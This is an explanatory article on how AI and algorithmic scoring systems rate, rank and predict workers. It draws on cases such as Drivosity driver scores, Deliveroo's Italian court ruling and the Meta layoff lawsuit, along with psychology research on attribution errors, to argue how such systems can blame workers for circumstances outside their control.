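# AI systems in employee performance management and the attribution errors they may automate

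## How AI systems score, rank and predict workers

In performance management, an employer judges how well people work and acts on that judgment through pay, promotion, coaching, warnings or dismissal. Supervisors used to do most of the judging themselves, helped by a few records such as sales totals and attendance sheets. Software now does a growing share of it, collecting records as people work and turning them into a performance score, which can be a number, a grade or a rank. Each piece of evidence behind the score, such as a sales figure, a call transcript or a customer rating, is called a signal.

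A performance score primarily describes a result, and a poor result can come from a weak sales territory or bad luck as well as from a poor worker. Employers tend to read the score as a description of the worker, but blaming or crediting workers for circumstances they don't control is an attribution error. People made this error long before they had software, and it is an open question whether AI systems correct it or entrench it.

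Waite (2026) reports in *AI Is Monitoring and Scoring Fast-Food Workers’ Every Move* that a Domino's store in North Texas asked Corrin Kearney, a few months into her job delivering pizzas, to install an app and keep it open during every shift. The technology comes from Drivosity, which sells driver monitoring to fast-food chains. It scores each trip from 0 to 100 based on acceleration, braking, cornering, speed and other factors, and a leaderboard in the store shows the results to the whole crew. Kearney says that drivers there have to stay above 85. Managers write up anyone who falls below, and eventually the driver loses access to the Domino's system. Wilkins (2026), in *Fast Food Companies Are Turning Restaurants Into AI Surveillance Panopticons*, equates such a lockout with dismissal because drivers cannot work without the app.

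Kearney is also a driver captain and has to write up colleagues based on scores that Kearney does not trust. According to Kearney, the app deducts points for braking hard to avoid a collision and for accelerating hard to join a highway. The score reflects how sharply the car slowed down but not the other car that made the driver brake. This way of scoring is fairly ordinary, but the account comes from one driver at one store, and neither Domino's nor Drivosity answered Waite's request for comment.

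### Activity and output scores

Kearney's trip score comes from the oldest and simplest kind of system, which counts and times work. In a warehouse, the software uses scans from a handheld device to calculate items per hour and compares that rate with a target. In sales, it compares deals closed with a quota. Delivery systems also track location and movement. The calculation is often just a sum, an average or a rate, perhaps weighted, and it produces a number or a place on a leaderboard. Employers use the result for bonuses and warnings and, in Kearney's store, to decide who may keep driving.

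Drivosity also sells HustleTime, which measures how fast an employee walks from the store to the car, how long the handover at the customer's door takes and how long the walk back takes. The company's website suggests that stores have workers compete for better scores. However, the handover time also depends on the customer, and one who has to look for their glasses can lengthen it as much as a slow driver can.

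Whether these systems count as AI is partly a matter of labelling. Drivosity advertises "cutting edge GPS and AI", but a program can average braking readings without AI. The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), a brief from the European Commission's research service, uses the wider term algorithmic management for programmed procedures that coordinate labour, with or without AI. That term is more useful here because both a simple average and a neural network can attribute the effects of a traffic jam to the driver.

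### Automated quality scoring

Counting output works badly for jobs that consist of talking to people. A call handler who gets through forty calls a day may be quick or may be rude. Employers have traditionally had a supervisor listen to a handful of calls and fill in a form. Software can now fill in the form for every call. It records and transcribes the conversation, then either searches the transcript for set phrases or gives it, with a checklist of what a good call contains, to a language model, an AI system trained on text that can read records and write or rate performance reviews. The software adds up the marks to score each call, and the worker's score is the average over many calls.

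Burger King's headset assistant, "Patty", transcribes drive-through conversations in real time and rates employees' friendliness by whether they use expressions such as "welcome to Burger King" and "thank you", according to Entrepreneur's *Fast Food Giant Is Using AI to Make Sure Human Employees Say ‘Please’*. The company told Fortune (2026) that key words are "one of many signals to help managers understand service patterns". The problem is inferring friendliness from those words. Mayu Tobin-Miyaji, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, calls the scoring of warmth or friendliness "sort of pseudoscience" in EPIC's *Fast Company* extract of November 2026, and warns that such tools may penalise workers for an accent or a disability.

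Co-op Legal Services, a British firm in the Co-op retail group, advises customers on wills, probate and estates. Rose (2026), in *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls*, relays a whistleblower's account from *The Guardian* that an OpenAI system assesses more than 50 aspects of each phone call, awards a percentage, and gives managers pass and fail marks, which they use to analyse staff performance. The firm says that AI lets it review all customer conversations and that it uses the system to provide consistent service and better "support, coaching and development for colleagues". It rejects the whistleblower's description of the system as "oppressive and dystopian" and says that it has received no formal complaints. Neither account mentions pay or dismissal.

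AI systems score written customer support in much the same way. Managers at Tailor Brands, a platform for people starting a business, used to read a portion of each employee's customer exchanges, or tickets. Cofounder Tom Lahat explains in *AI Can Evaluate Staff. Should It?* (Sweeney, 2026) that AI now scores every ticket every day, and that managers typically read an employee's highest- and lowest-scoring ones before giving feedback. This uses managers' time efficiently, but it also steers them towards the tickets in which an unusually kind or angry customer is most likely to have affected the score.

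If a supervisor hears only four calls a month, one bad call lowers a handler's average a lot. Scoring all four hundred solves this problem, because each call then has little effect. But if the phone system routes complaints to one handler, that handler's calls will be harder than a colleague's, and scoring more of them makes the average more precise but no fairer.

### Predictions of performance and departure

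A prediction system uses much the same signals, plus personnel records such as length of service, pay, past ratings and moves between teams. Its designers fit a statistical model that links the earlier records of current and former employees to known outcomes, such as leaving, promotion or top ratings. They then apply the model to people whose outcomes are still unknown. The output is usually a probability, which describes people with records like the employee's. If a well-calibrated model gives an employee a 30% chance of leaving within a year, about 30 in every 100 people with similar records left within a year. Managers may use the prediction to offer someone a raise before they resign, pick candidates for promotion, or decide whom to let go.

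Maasland and Weißmüller (2022) note in *Blame the Machine?* that employers can use computer-generated scores to predict future performance as well as to describe the present. They trace "people analytics", the general name for mining personnel data, back to Xerox Services in 2010. They list Google, Microsoft, the bank ING and the online retailer Zalando among its later users, though not every firm they list necessarily used it to make predictions. They also cite a 2017 Deloitte survey in which 71% of 10,400 firms rated people analytics a high priority, which is a better measure of interest than of use.

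Unlike the simpler scores, a predictive model that learns from past ratings also learns their errors, because its training treats those ratings as correct.

### Language models that draft or rate reviews

Managers have begun to use language models to draft annual reviews, which are mostly prose. The manager supplies notes, goals, colleagues' comments and perhaps some of the scores already described. The model writes a draft and can propose a rating if asked. The text then goes into the file that the employer consults when deciding pay and promotion. Sweeney names JPMorganChase and SAP among the companies that use AI in employee evaluations, for purposes ranging from analysing data to drawing up improvement plans.

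Tiffany Keller Hansbrough, who studies leadership at Binghamton University, told Sweeney that AI should not write comments about a person's performance because "AI didn't see the performance". She accepts its use for analysing data and for softening the tone of feedback that a manager has written. Her objection applies even to a fluent and fair-minded draft, and it matters particularly for attribution because prose tends to explain performance, while a bare number gives no reason for it. If a note reads "two reports late in March" and the AI's draft says "needs to work on time management", the draft has turned a result into a trait without any support from the note. The reports may have been late because the data arrived late.

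In practice, these types of system overlap. The system at Co-op Legal Services, which a whistleblower attributes to OpenAI, scores calls, and those scores could easily be used to draft a performance review or make a forecast about the worker.

### How common they are

The best figures come from an OECD survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six member countries, published in February 2025 in the working paper behind *Algorithmic management in the workplace*. Managers said which of 15 kinds of tool their firm provides. Four of the 15 concern evaluation: software that sets targets, rewards good performance, sanctions poor performance or maintains a leaderboard.

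| Share of managers whose firm provides | Any tool | Tools that instruct | Tools that monitor | Tools that evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

The US figures are very high, with more than three-quarters of the US managers reporting ten or more of the 15 tools. However, a firm counts if it has even one tool, the OECD's definition includes software that only collects data about workers, and the tools need not involve AI. The last column is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of firms that have AI scoring their staff. Firms also hold back where the stakes are higher. Across all six countries, 23% had tools that reward good performance, while 14% had tools that sanction poor performance.

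A survey of workers gives lower figures than the OECD's count of firms. The Joint Research Centre ran the survey in 2024 and 2025, and it is representative of the working-age population in every EU member state. It found that software allocates the schedules of 24% of EU workers and the tasks of 21%, and that automatic evaluation is much rarer. About 9% of workers are evaluated automatically and also monitored in what they do on their computers, calls or email, and another 2% are subject to every main type of monitoring and algorithmic management at once. These figures don't really conflict with the OECD's, because a company with one leaderboard in one sales team adds a whole firm to the OECD's count but only a few people to the Joint Research Centre's. Workers may also be unaware of some of the software that evaluates them.

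In Europe, automatic evaluation is most common in finance, wholesale and retail, accommodation and food, and information technology. Call centres stand out even compared with these sectors. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) reports that 81.3% of survey respondents in UK telecoms and finance call centres were under constant voice recording.

Figures on the use of language models in performance reviews come from private companies' polls and differ widely. TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review*, published in October 2026, reports a survey of 1,000 managers by the company Headway in which 33% had used AI to write feedback or prepare a review. A similar survey a year earlier found 41%. A 2025 Resume Builder poll of more than 1,300 managers, cited by Sweeney, found 91% using AI to assess performance and 88%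 using it to write performance improvement plans, the formal warnings that often precede dismissal. The 41% and 91% figures date from about the same time and cannot both describe managers in general. About a third seems the safer guess. The fall from 41% to 33% is probably weak evidence of a decline, since the two surveys were only similar.

### Advising and deciding

EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, found in a study of European workplaces that most current applications assist or augment human managers and do not fully automate decisions, though they often make work more intense. Burger King's description of Patty fits this, as does the practice at Tailor Brands, where Lahat wants to know that a manager reviewed the scores and gave "actual feedback". Kearney's store mixes human and automated decisions. People write the warnings, but a driver with enough low scores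 cannot log in.

A system that formally advises may in effect decide. Kearney signs write-ups while believing that the scores behind them are sometimes wrong. A manager who wants to overrule a score needs the authority to do so and some idea of how the score was produced. The OECD's survey suggests that managers often lack that understanding. Among managers who use algorithmic tools, 27% said they could not follow the logic of the decisions or recommendations, and 28% said it was unclear who would be accountable for a wrong one. However, 60% thought the tools had improved their own decisions.

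Managers may not want to hand personnel decisions to an algorithm. In an online experiment, Maasland and Weißmüller asked 288 young professionals and graduate students in Germany to decide on either promotions or dismissals, with the option of delegating to an algorithm. Participants showed some tendency to delegate dismissals more readily, consistent with a wish to avoid blame, but the effect depended heavily on whether they had been able to test the algorithm beforehand and how much they trusted it. Their general reluctance to use the algorithm outweighed their wish to shift responsibility. The participants were volunteers whose decisions affected no real employees, so the finding may not carry over to managers with many reviews to finish by a deadline.

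### A simple model of a result

Whichever system produces the score, it starts from results, and it helps to write down what a result consists of:

observed result = disposition + circumstances + chance

Disposition means a worker's lasting traits, mainly ability and habitual effort. Circumstances are outside influences on the worker's results, such as territory, shift, customers, equipment, or a period of illness or leave. Chance is the variation that neither explains.

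Suppose a careful driver at a store like Kearney's would score 92 on an average route. The store is beside a highway, and the merge lowers the score by 5 points a trip. Tonight a van pulls out, and the emergency stop takes off another 4, so the driver scores 92 − 5 − 4 = 83. A colleague at a second store drives less carefully and would score 84 on an average route, but quiet streets add 3 points and a lucky run of green lights adds 1, for a score of 88. With the threshold at 85, the company warns the better driver and not the worse one. Both scores are accurate records of the trips, but a manager or a rule makes an error by treating them as facts about the drivers.

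Adding the parts together is a simplification. A gifted salesperson may gain more from a rich territory than a mediocre salesperson does, in which case the parts multiply. The sum still shows the basic difficulty, which is that the employer sees only the total and wants to know one of its three parts.

A base rate is how common something is in the relevant group before anyone considers the evidence about a particular person. If 4 in 100 drivers are dangerous, the base rate of dangerous drivers is 4%. Reliability, measured from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between workers. At a reliability of 0.3, 70% of the variation in leaderboard scores comes from something else.

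The reliability of worker scores is easy to overestimate. The usual check is whether the same people score high and low from one month to the next, but scores can also stay consistent because working conditions do. A driver based beside a highway has to make the same merge every night, so her scores will be similar for as long as she works there.

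## What an attribution error is

An attribution is a judgment about what caused something, and an attribution error is a mistaken one. The Austrian psychologist Fritz Heider began the study of attribution with his 1958 book *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations*. He observed that people constantly explain one another's behavior by causes either inside the person (ability and effort) or outside (luck and the situation). In *AI in the Workplace*, a doctoral dissertation in accounting, Hudspeth (2025) applies the same division to appraisals, where a manager has to decide what caused an employee's good or bad year.

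A manager who attributes a brilliant salesperson's results to a rich territory also makes an attribution error. Psychologists have mostly documented the opposite mistake, in which people attribute the effects of circumstances or chance to disposition.

AI tools add another outside cause for managers to weigh. Hudspeth had experienced managers read news articles that presented AI as either reliable or unreliable, then evaluate an employee who used AI. Managers who had read that it was unreliable gave the employee more of the credit for a success, but the articles did not affect how managers assigned blame for a failure. So a manager's general beliefs about a tool can shift the credit for a particular result, though the experiment could not show which managers were right.

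### From Heider to Ross

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, tested how far people allow for outside pressure. They gave 51 students at Duke University a short essay on Castro's Cuba, supposedly another student's exam answer, and asked them to estimate the writer's true opinion. Some students learned that the writer had been free to choose a side. Others learned that the exam question had required the writer either to defend Castro or to criticise him. The estimates could range from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for him).

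| | Essay for Castro | Essay against Castro |
|---|---|---|
| Writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 |
| Exam question set the side | 44.1 | 22.9 |

If readers had inferred nothing about a writer's views from an assigned essay, the two numbers in the bottom row would be about equal. The readers did make some allowance for the assignment, since the gap between the columns shrank from 42 points to 21. Jones and Harris suspected that some students had missed the instructions, so they ran a second experiment in which some readers first had to write an assigned essay themselves, but the tendency persisted. They concluded that people do take constraints into account but "perhaps do not weight these factors as heavily" as a rational analysis would. The finding has held up reasonably well. FORRT's *Cultural variation in correspondence bias*, an entry in a database of replications, records that the large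 Many Labs 2 project reproduced a later version of the essay experiment in 2018.

In 1977, the Stanford psychologist Lee Ross coined the term "fundamental attribution error" for people's tendency to overestimate how much character influences what others do and underestimate how much the situation does. Many researchers now call it correspondence bias, because observers assume that a person's behaviour corresponds to their disposition. Ross later came to think that the truly fundamental error is "the illusion of objectivity", people's sense that they see things as they are, according to *Lee Ross Shares the Evolution of His Signature Work*, published by the Association for Psychological Science.

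An experiment that Ross published in the same year with Teresa Amabile and Julia Steinmetz more obviously resembles the workplace. The experimenters randomly assigned people to write quiz questions or answer them, and onlookers rated the question-writers as more knowledgeable, even though anyone looks knowledgeable when they can choose the questions. But Swift, Moore and colleagues (2013), in *Inflated Applicants*, point out that the onlookers could hardly have done better. They had watched only one pair, so they didn't know how many questions a typical contestant would get right and couldn't tell how much to correct for the question-writer's advantage.

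### Kelley's three questions

In 1967 the American social psychologist Harold Kelley described how a careful observer could find the cause of a person's result. The observer asks whether others get the same result (consensus), whether this person gets it elsewhere (distinctiveness), and whether it recurs (consistency).

Suppose customers give a call handler on a bank's complaints line 2.8 stars out of 5 in March, when handlers across the bank average 4.1. If her colleagues on that line average 2.9, she averaged 4.2 on general enquiries last autumn, and her complaints ratings have stayed below 3 for months, the complaints line is the likely cause. If her colleagues average 4.0 and she also got 2.8 on general enquiries, the low rating probably has to do with her. If her ratings on the same line jump between 2.5 and 4.3 from month to month, the low March rating may be due to chance or to something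 temporary, such as a banking outage.

Recurrence is the easiest of the three to check, because software stores every month's score. But steady scores don't show whether the worker or the job causes them, as with the driver based beside a highway. Comparing her with colleagues requires a group that really does the same work. The bank can see how she does elsewhere only if it has moved her at some point, and many workers never move.

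### Errors that look similar

Evaluators make other errors too, and correcting one may not correct the others. Leniency is perhaps the most familiar. Marchegiani, Reggiani and Rizzolli (2016) describe consistent findings that supervisors overrate their staff. A supervisor who gives everyone on every line five stars is lenient, but has not blamed anyone for being assigned to the complaints line.

In a halo effect, a general impression of someone influences judgments of specific things about them. Bauch, Kotzian and Weißenberger (2020), in *Likeability in subjective performance evaluations*, found that managers showed this kind of distortion by giving more weight to performance measures that agreed with how much they liked a subordinate. A supervisor who enjoys a call handler's jokes might focus on her short calls and overlook her missed callbacks. She may be fully responsible for all of those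 results, so the supervisor can be right about what caused them and still weigh them wrongly.

Group stereotyping uses a belief about a group in place of evidence about the person. In *Grade Inflation and the Interpretation of Labor Market Signals*, Pu, Abel and Carpenter (2026) had 926 Americans act as hiring managers and offer wages to candidates based on their gender and a letter grade in maths. Managers who strongly believed that men are better at maths paid men and women nearly the same when grades ran from C- to A+. When grades ran only from A- to A+, and so carried less information, they offered men a premium worth about 45 points on the SAT, the American college entrance test. Managers who believed that women are better favoured women in the same way. These managers had not misread the cause of any result. They had too little evidence about the person and relied on a belief about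 the group instead, whereas an evaluator who reads too much into a few results gives too little weight to information about the group.

*A normative theory of luck* describes outcome bias as judging a decision by how it turned out instead of how the person made it. Suppose a handler follows every step of the identity check, but a skilled impostor gets through. A supervisor who marks the call as badly handled shows outcome bias, even if the supervisor draws no conclusion about the handler's abilities. If the supervisor also adds "careless" to the handler's file, that is an attribution error as well.

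Measurement noise is a fault in the record. If transcription software mishears "thank you" and the call loses a mark, the score is wrong before anyone has tried to explain it. The noise becomes an attribution error only when somebody treats it as a fact about the worker. The trip scores in Corrin Kearney's account are the reverse case, because the app may have measured the hard braking perfectly and the manager may still have blamed the wrong driver.

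### Evaluators who did not discount easy conditions

In a real office, nobody knows exactly how much of a result came from circumstances, so it is hard to show that an evaluator got the cause wrong. Don Moore, Samuel Swift, Zachariah Sharek and Francesca Gino avoided this problem by telling evaluators how easy the conditions had been. In three experiments published in 2010, people choosing among applicants favoured those who owed their high marks to lenient grading. The participants were college students, and the team's 2013 paper studied professionals.

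Swift and colleagues asked 23 staff members from the admissions office of a selective American university to each choose four of nine fictional applicants to a business school. The applicants' colleges were equally good, and the instructions stated this. The colleges differed only in how generously they graded, with average grades of 2.4, 3.0 or 3.6 on the American four-point scale. Each page showed the applicant's grade, the college's average and the difference between them. The table gives the share of applicants the staff admitted.

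| College's average grade | Applicant 0.3 below average | Applicant at the average | Applicant 0.3 above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0% | 9% | 26% |
| 3.0 | 4% | 57% | 87% |
| 3.6 | 30% | 91% | 96% |

If the staff had properly discounted the colleges' leniency, the percentages would be the same all the way down each column. Instead, they admitted 91% of the average students from the lenient colleges and 26% of the best students from the strict ones. They did make some allowance for grading standards. Raising an applicant's standing among classmates by 0.6 of a grade point added 58 percentage points to the admission rate, while it took an extra 1.2 points on the college's average to add 60. A point of leniency therefore counted for roughly half as much as a point the applicant had earned, when it should not have counted at all.

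In the second study, which is closer to performance management, 129 executives with an average of 18 years' work experience rated twelve candidates for promotion at an airline. Each candidate ran an airport, and the executives saw what share of its flights had left on time in the five years before the candidate took over and in the five years since. Half the airports were easy, with a record of about 85% of flights leaving on time, and half were hard, with a record of about 70%. Candidates who beat their airport's record by five percentage points scored 5.84 out of 7 for promotion at an easy airport and 5.19 at a hard one. The gap was similar for average and weak candidates.

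The executives did much better than the admissions staff. By a rough calculation from the ratings, a point of punctuality the manager had inherited counted for about a seventh as much as a point the manager had added. One possible reason is that the executives could directly compare the years before and after. That would fit with *Individual Differences in Correspondence Bias* (Scopelliti et al., 2018), which found that people differ in how prone they are to the bias and that making information about the situation easier to process helps those most prone to it.

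The evaluators may have suspected that lenient colleges attract better students, or that the last few points of punctuality are the hardest to gain. A third study ruled out such explanations. Online participants bet on contestants in a game of guessing people's weight. The researchers had picked three of the six contestants at random and counted their guesses as right if they came within 30 pounds, while the other three had to come within 4. Participants knew this and could see every guess, yet 81% of their picks were leniently graded contestants. The mistake made little difference here, since the contestants they chose went on to get 3.56 answers right out of ten, against 3.67 for the three most accurate.

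Finally, Swift and colleagues analysed real admissions to four MBA programmes, starting from records of 56,796 applicants. They compared applicants with similar test scores, work experience and college rankings. An applicant whose college's average grade was 0.17 points higher had 31% higher odds of a better outcome. This is the weakest evidence of an error among the four studies, because lenient colleges may be better in ways that rankings miss. Admissions offices also may not know every college's average, and the staff in the first study thought they had it for only about 62% of applicants.

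Gino is a co-author of both papers. In June 2023 Harvard put Gino on leave and asked journals to retract four other articles over concerns about data tampering, which Gino denies. Many Co-Authors, a project by six of Gino's collaborators, then asked colleagues to report who had handled the data in each joint paper. Moore reported that Gino collected none of the data for the 2010 experiments or the 2013 studies. This is one co-author's account, but independent evidence also supports the papers' findings. In the wage experiment, Pu and colleagues showed some managers grades from B- to B+ and others grades from A- to A+. The managers understood that the two scales were equally informative, but they still paid more for the As.

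### Objections to the idea

In 2006, the psychologist Bertram Malle published a meta-analysis of 173 studies of a related claim, the actor-observer difference. This is the claim that people explain their own behaviour by the situation and other people's by character. Malle found an average difference close to zero. People did tend to explain their own failures by the situation, but the pattern reversed for successes.

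This result undermines the common view that, in appraisals, the worker sees the circumstances and the manager sees only the person. It does not contradict the admissions and airport experiments, because the studies that Malle pooled compared two people's explanations without checking whether either was correct. It is also a reason to be cautious about workers' own accounts, since a salesperson who blames the territory for a bad quarter may take credit for a good one. More broadly, *Ability or luck*, a 2023 systematic review, found only partial support for the consensus that people systematically misjudge the causes of success, and much depended on context.

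Another objection is that reading a person's disposition from constrained behaviour can be rational. Jennings (2010), in *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions*, worked this out for the Castro experiment. Put attitudes on a scale from −4 to 4, and let *s* stand for the strength of the pressure on the writer, from 0 (none) to 1 (irresistible). Then:

expected essay = (1 − *s*) × own attitude + *s* × assigned position

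Suppose the teacher assigns position +2 and *s* is 0.5. A writer whose own attitude is −2 will produce a lukewarm essay, at 0, while a writer at +2 will produce one at +2. So a wholehearted essay is evidence that the writer believes it, even though the teacher chose the side. The reader should use Bayes' rule to combine that evidence with how common each attitude is. An assigned essay provides no evidence of the writer's attitude only if the teacher assigned sides without regard to attitude and the pressure worked equally well on everyone.

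The model closely reproduces the averages from 1967. It also fits the answers of 127 further students, but this is weaker evidence because Jennings chose the value of *s* that fitted those students best. Still, it seems fair to conclude that people reason sensibly from their assumptions and that some of those assumptions are wrong. Other studies have compared readers' estimates with writers' own reports and found that the readers trusted the essay too much.

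A manager who looks at poor sales in a poor territory can reason in the same way. A very good salesperson would have sold something even there, so the poor sales do count against this one. How much they count depends on how much the territory reduces sales, which the manager usually has to guess. This defence works wherever the effect of circumstances is unknown, as it is in most workplaces. It does not excuse the admissions staff or the people betting on the weight-guessing game, who had the figures.

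### Where a machine can commit the error

A program that averages braking readings can make an attribution error even though it has no theory of human character. *On the Robustness and Generality of the Correspondence Bias* reports that people make the same mistake about inanimate objects, even when avoiding it takes only a simple subtraction. Following the sum in the previous section, we can estimate disposition by subtracting the effect of circumstances from the result and allowing for chance. A program that skips the subtraction gets the same wrong answer as a person who skips it, and this can happen at three points.

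The error can come from the data. If an app records a driver's braking but not the traffic, even a sophisticated model cannot correct for the braking that traffic caused.

The error can also enter through the model, when the data include the circumstances but the calculation misuses them. Suppose an airline trained a model on the 129 executives' ratings, with each airport's punctuality as one of the inputs. The executives rated managers at the punctual airports about half a point higher, so the model would learn to add about half a point there too. This would make it look more accurate by the usual test of how closely its predictions match the ratings. Language models also pick up biases from human writing. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) found each of 30 human biases in at least some of 20 models.

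The third source of attribution errors is the people who read the output, when they treat an accurate score for a trip as a judgment of the driver. Swift and colleagues note that people make this mistake more when they are busy or distracted, and less when they have to justify their conclusions to others, so a supervisor with fifty scores to approve by Friday is more likely to make it. People can also overlook chance. Hong and Henrich (2026), in *Chance neglect in performance judgments*, tested 1,387 people in China and the United States and found that many ignored how often guessing succeeds, for instance in predicting a baby's sex.

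The remedy depends on where the error enters. The employer may need to collect new records, change the calculation, or change what managers may do with a score. Software has one real strength here. If the size of an advantage is known and the software is designed to subtract it, it will do so every time, unlike the experienced admissions staff.

### The argument in five premises

The claim that AI automates attribution errors combines several separate claims, and it is easier to test them one at a time.

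1. **Results mix causes.** A worker's results depend on circumstances and chance as well as disposition, and circumstances differ between workers.
2. **Systems miss circumstances.** The records or the calculation leave out much of what affected the result from outside.
3. **Systems over-read few results.** They treat a short streak or a small sample as firm evidence of disposition.
4. **Scores reinforce themselves.** A score changes the work, pay or attention that a worker gets, and so pushes later results towards the score.
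5. **Audits and appeals do not catch the mistakes.** Neither the employer's checks nor the worker's complaints correct the score in time.

The conclusion is that AI turns a manager's occasional misjudgment into a lasting fact about how an employer treats a worker.

Circumstances distort a ranking only when they differ between workers. If every driver in a store had to make the same highway merge, it would lower all their scores equally and leave the ranking unchanged, though some drivers could still fall unfairly below a fixed threshold of 85. Missing circumstances and over-reading can each cause an error alone. More data helps with over-reading but not with missing circumstances.

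Those claims establish just that a system makes errors. The errors become entrenched only if the score affects the next result or nobody corrects it. An employer with an effective appeals process could use a fairly crude scoring system without doing lasting harm, although workers would spend a lot of time appealing.

Even if all five premises hold for a system, it may be no worse than the supervisor it replaced, because the human evaluators in the experiments made the same mistake with better information than most managers have. But the pattern of errors changes. Supervisors differ, so a worker whom one of them misjudges may do better under the next, whereas a scoring formula makes the same mistake about everyone on the complaints line every month it runs. An employer that finds the mistake can also correct it for all of them at once.

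## Circumstances that scores leave out

The second premise, that scoring systems miss many of the outside circumstances that affect a worker's result, covers three faults. For example, a delivery driver may brake hard because a van pulls out. If the app measures only the car's movement, it doesn't record the van. If a dashcam films the van but the formula counts every hard stop alike, the van is recorded but doesn't affect the score. If the company excuses all hard braking near a highway, it uses the circumstance wrongly, because it also excuses drivers who tailgate there. Fixing the first fault requires new data, while fixing the second requires only a change to the formula, which is usually cheaper.

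Most of the evidence comes from disputes between workers and companies. Disputes can show how a fault arises, but they are a poor guide to how common it is, since people with fair scores rarely sue.

### Missed shifts at Deliveroo

Until November 2020, riders for the food delivery company Deliveroo in Italy could book their working hours a week ahead, and a score determined how early they could start booking. On Mondays the 15% of riders with the best scores could book from 11:00, the next 25% from 15:00 and everyone else from 17:00, when they had to choose from the remaining hours. One rider, Antonio Prisco, testified that he could book up to 40 hours when he was in the top group, 13 to 17 in the middle group and one or two in the bottom group.

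The score had two parts. *Affidabilità*, or dependability, fell when a rider did not log in from inside the delivery zone within 15 minutes of the start of a booked session. The other part counted how often the rider was available between 20:00 and 22:00 from Friday to Sunday. The rider's reason for missing a session made almost no difference to the score.

Three unions sued Deliveroo, and on 31 December 2020 a judge at the Tribunale di Bologna (2021) ruled that the booking system was discriminatory. Deliveroo acknowledged that the platform "does not know and does not want to know" why a rider stays away, and argued that this suited self-employed people who are free to work or not. The judge disagreed, finding that it was indirect discrimination to treat someone who skips a shift on a whim the same as someone who is on strike, ill or looking after a sick child. Indirect discrimination occurs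 when a rule looks neutral but puts a protected group at a disadvantage.

Deliveroo's own witness showed that the company could have recorded why riders missed shifts. It already corrected scores in two situations, when an accident kept a rider off consecutive shifts and when the platform crashed. In those cases, staff ran a program that simulated the missed attendance and restored the rider's score. The judge concluded that ignoring every other reason was a deliberate choice.

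The court ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000 and publish the ruling, although the company had already dropped the scores from its booking system. The ruling is the firmest finding in any of these cases, but it came from a summary procedure. The unions only had to present facts that suggested discrimination, and did not have to identify a rider who had lost work by striking. Deliveroo then had to disprove discrimination, and it never explained exactly how it calculated the scores. *Behind the Scenes of Deliveroo's Algorithm* (Purificato, 2021) describes the system as "potentially discriminatory", which fits the evidence well. The ruling established how the score treated absences, but not how many hours of work riders lost because of it.

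### Protected leave at Meta

A similar dispute at Meta, the owner of Facebook, is unresolved. In April 2026 the company announced that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of its workforce, and 26 of the people selected for layoffs sued in July. According to *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave* (Tilo, 2026), the complaint alleges that Meta ranked staff using signals such as their keystrokes and how many AI tokens they used (tokens are the units of text that AI models process). Someone on maternity leave produces neither, and the complaint alleges that Meta did not adjust these signals for legally protected leave.

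Leave is about the easiest circumstance to record, because the employer has to approve it. If the allegation is true, Meta had the information and failed to use it. Using it well takes care, though. Suppose two employees each produce 50 units of measured output in a normal week. Over 26 weeks, one works throughout, while the other is on leave for 12 weeks and works at half speed for the first two weeks back.

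| | No leave | 12 weeks of leave |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 1,300 | 650 |
| Output per week worked | 50 | 46.4 |
| Output per week worked, without the first two weeks back | 50 | 50 |

Dividing by weeks worked removes most of the difference, but the employee who took leave still scores 7% lower than an equally good colleague, which could affect a ranking.

Meta denies the claims. Sellers (2026), in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*, reports a sworn statement by Linh Doan, a human resources director at Meta. Doan said business leaders chose whom to lay off based on job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location, function, skills and the efficiency of the reporting structure. Doan also said that AI made none of the selections and that no one was selected because of leave.

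This reply would refute the claim that AI picked the names, but it leaves open whether leave affected the past ratings, which are on Meta's own list. The complaint describes an employee who couldn't work because of an injury and whose manager linked his lower rating to "broken time." If that is accurate, a human ignored the injury and the mistake persisted in the rating. Carlton Fields' *Lawsuit Challenges Meta's Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions* explains that US law forbids employers to treat protected leave as a "negative factor" in any employment decision. This applies whether a person or a program does it.

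The 26 plaintiffs' cases alone cannot show that Meta's layoffs fell disproportionately on people who had taken protected leave. All 26 had taken such leave (Fortune, 2026), but that is why they could join the suit. If one in ten Meta employees had taken protected leave in the previous two years, about 800 of the 8,000 people laid off would be expected to be leave-takers even if leave played no part in the selection. Testing for a pattern requires comparing the share of leave-takers among those laid off with their share of the whole workforce.

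So far the plaintiffs have had little success in court. In July Judge William Orrick refused an emergency order to stop the layoffs. He found "serious questions going to the merits" but no likelihood that the plaintiffs would win, because the two sides' statements conflicted and nobody had yet tested Meta's account. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* reports that he also ordered Meta to explain how it had selected four plaintiffs who risked losing their visas. Miller (2026), in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*, reports that by 24 August he was still not persuaded that the plaintiffs were likely to succeed. In arbitration they can ask for an independent audit of the layoffs, but the hearings are individual and confidential, so the public may never learn the answer.

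### Other drivers and angry callers

Corrin Kearney's app had no record of other cars. Amazon's delivery vans have four-lens cameras that often record other cars, but drivers say the system still marks them down when someone cuts them off, according to *Amazon's AI Cameras Are Punishing Drivers for Mistakes They Didn't Make* (2021). Vice interviewed six drivers and the owner of a delivery company for the article.

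An internal Amazon document shows how this could happen. The cameras, made by Netradyne, register a "following distance" event whenever the van is 0.6 seconds or less behind the vehicle in front, which is about 26 feet at 30 miles an hour. A car that changes lanes 20 feet ahead triggers an event before the van's driver can react. Amazon rates delivery companies on the number of events per trip, and those with the top rating, "fantastic", typically have no more than five events per 100 trips. One such lane change every 20 trips would be enough to reach that rate. A company that misses the top rating can lose its bonus, and drivers can lose theirs.

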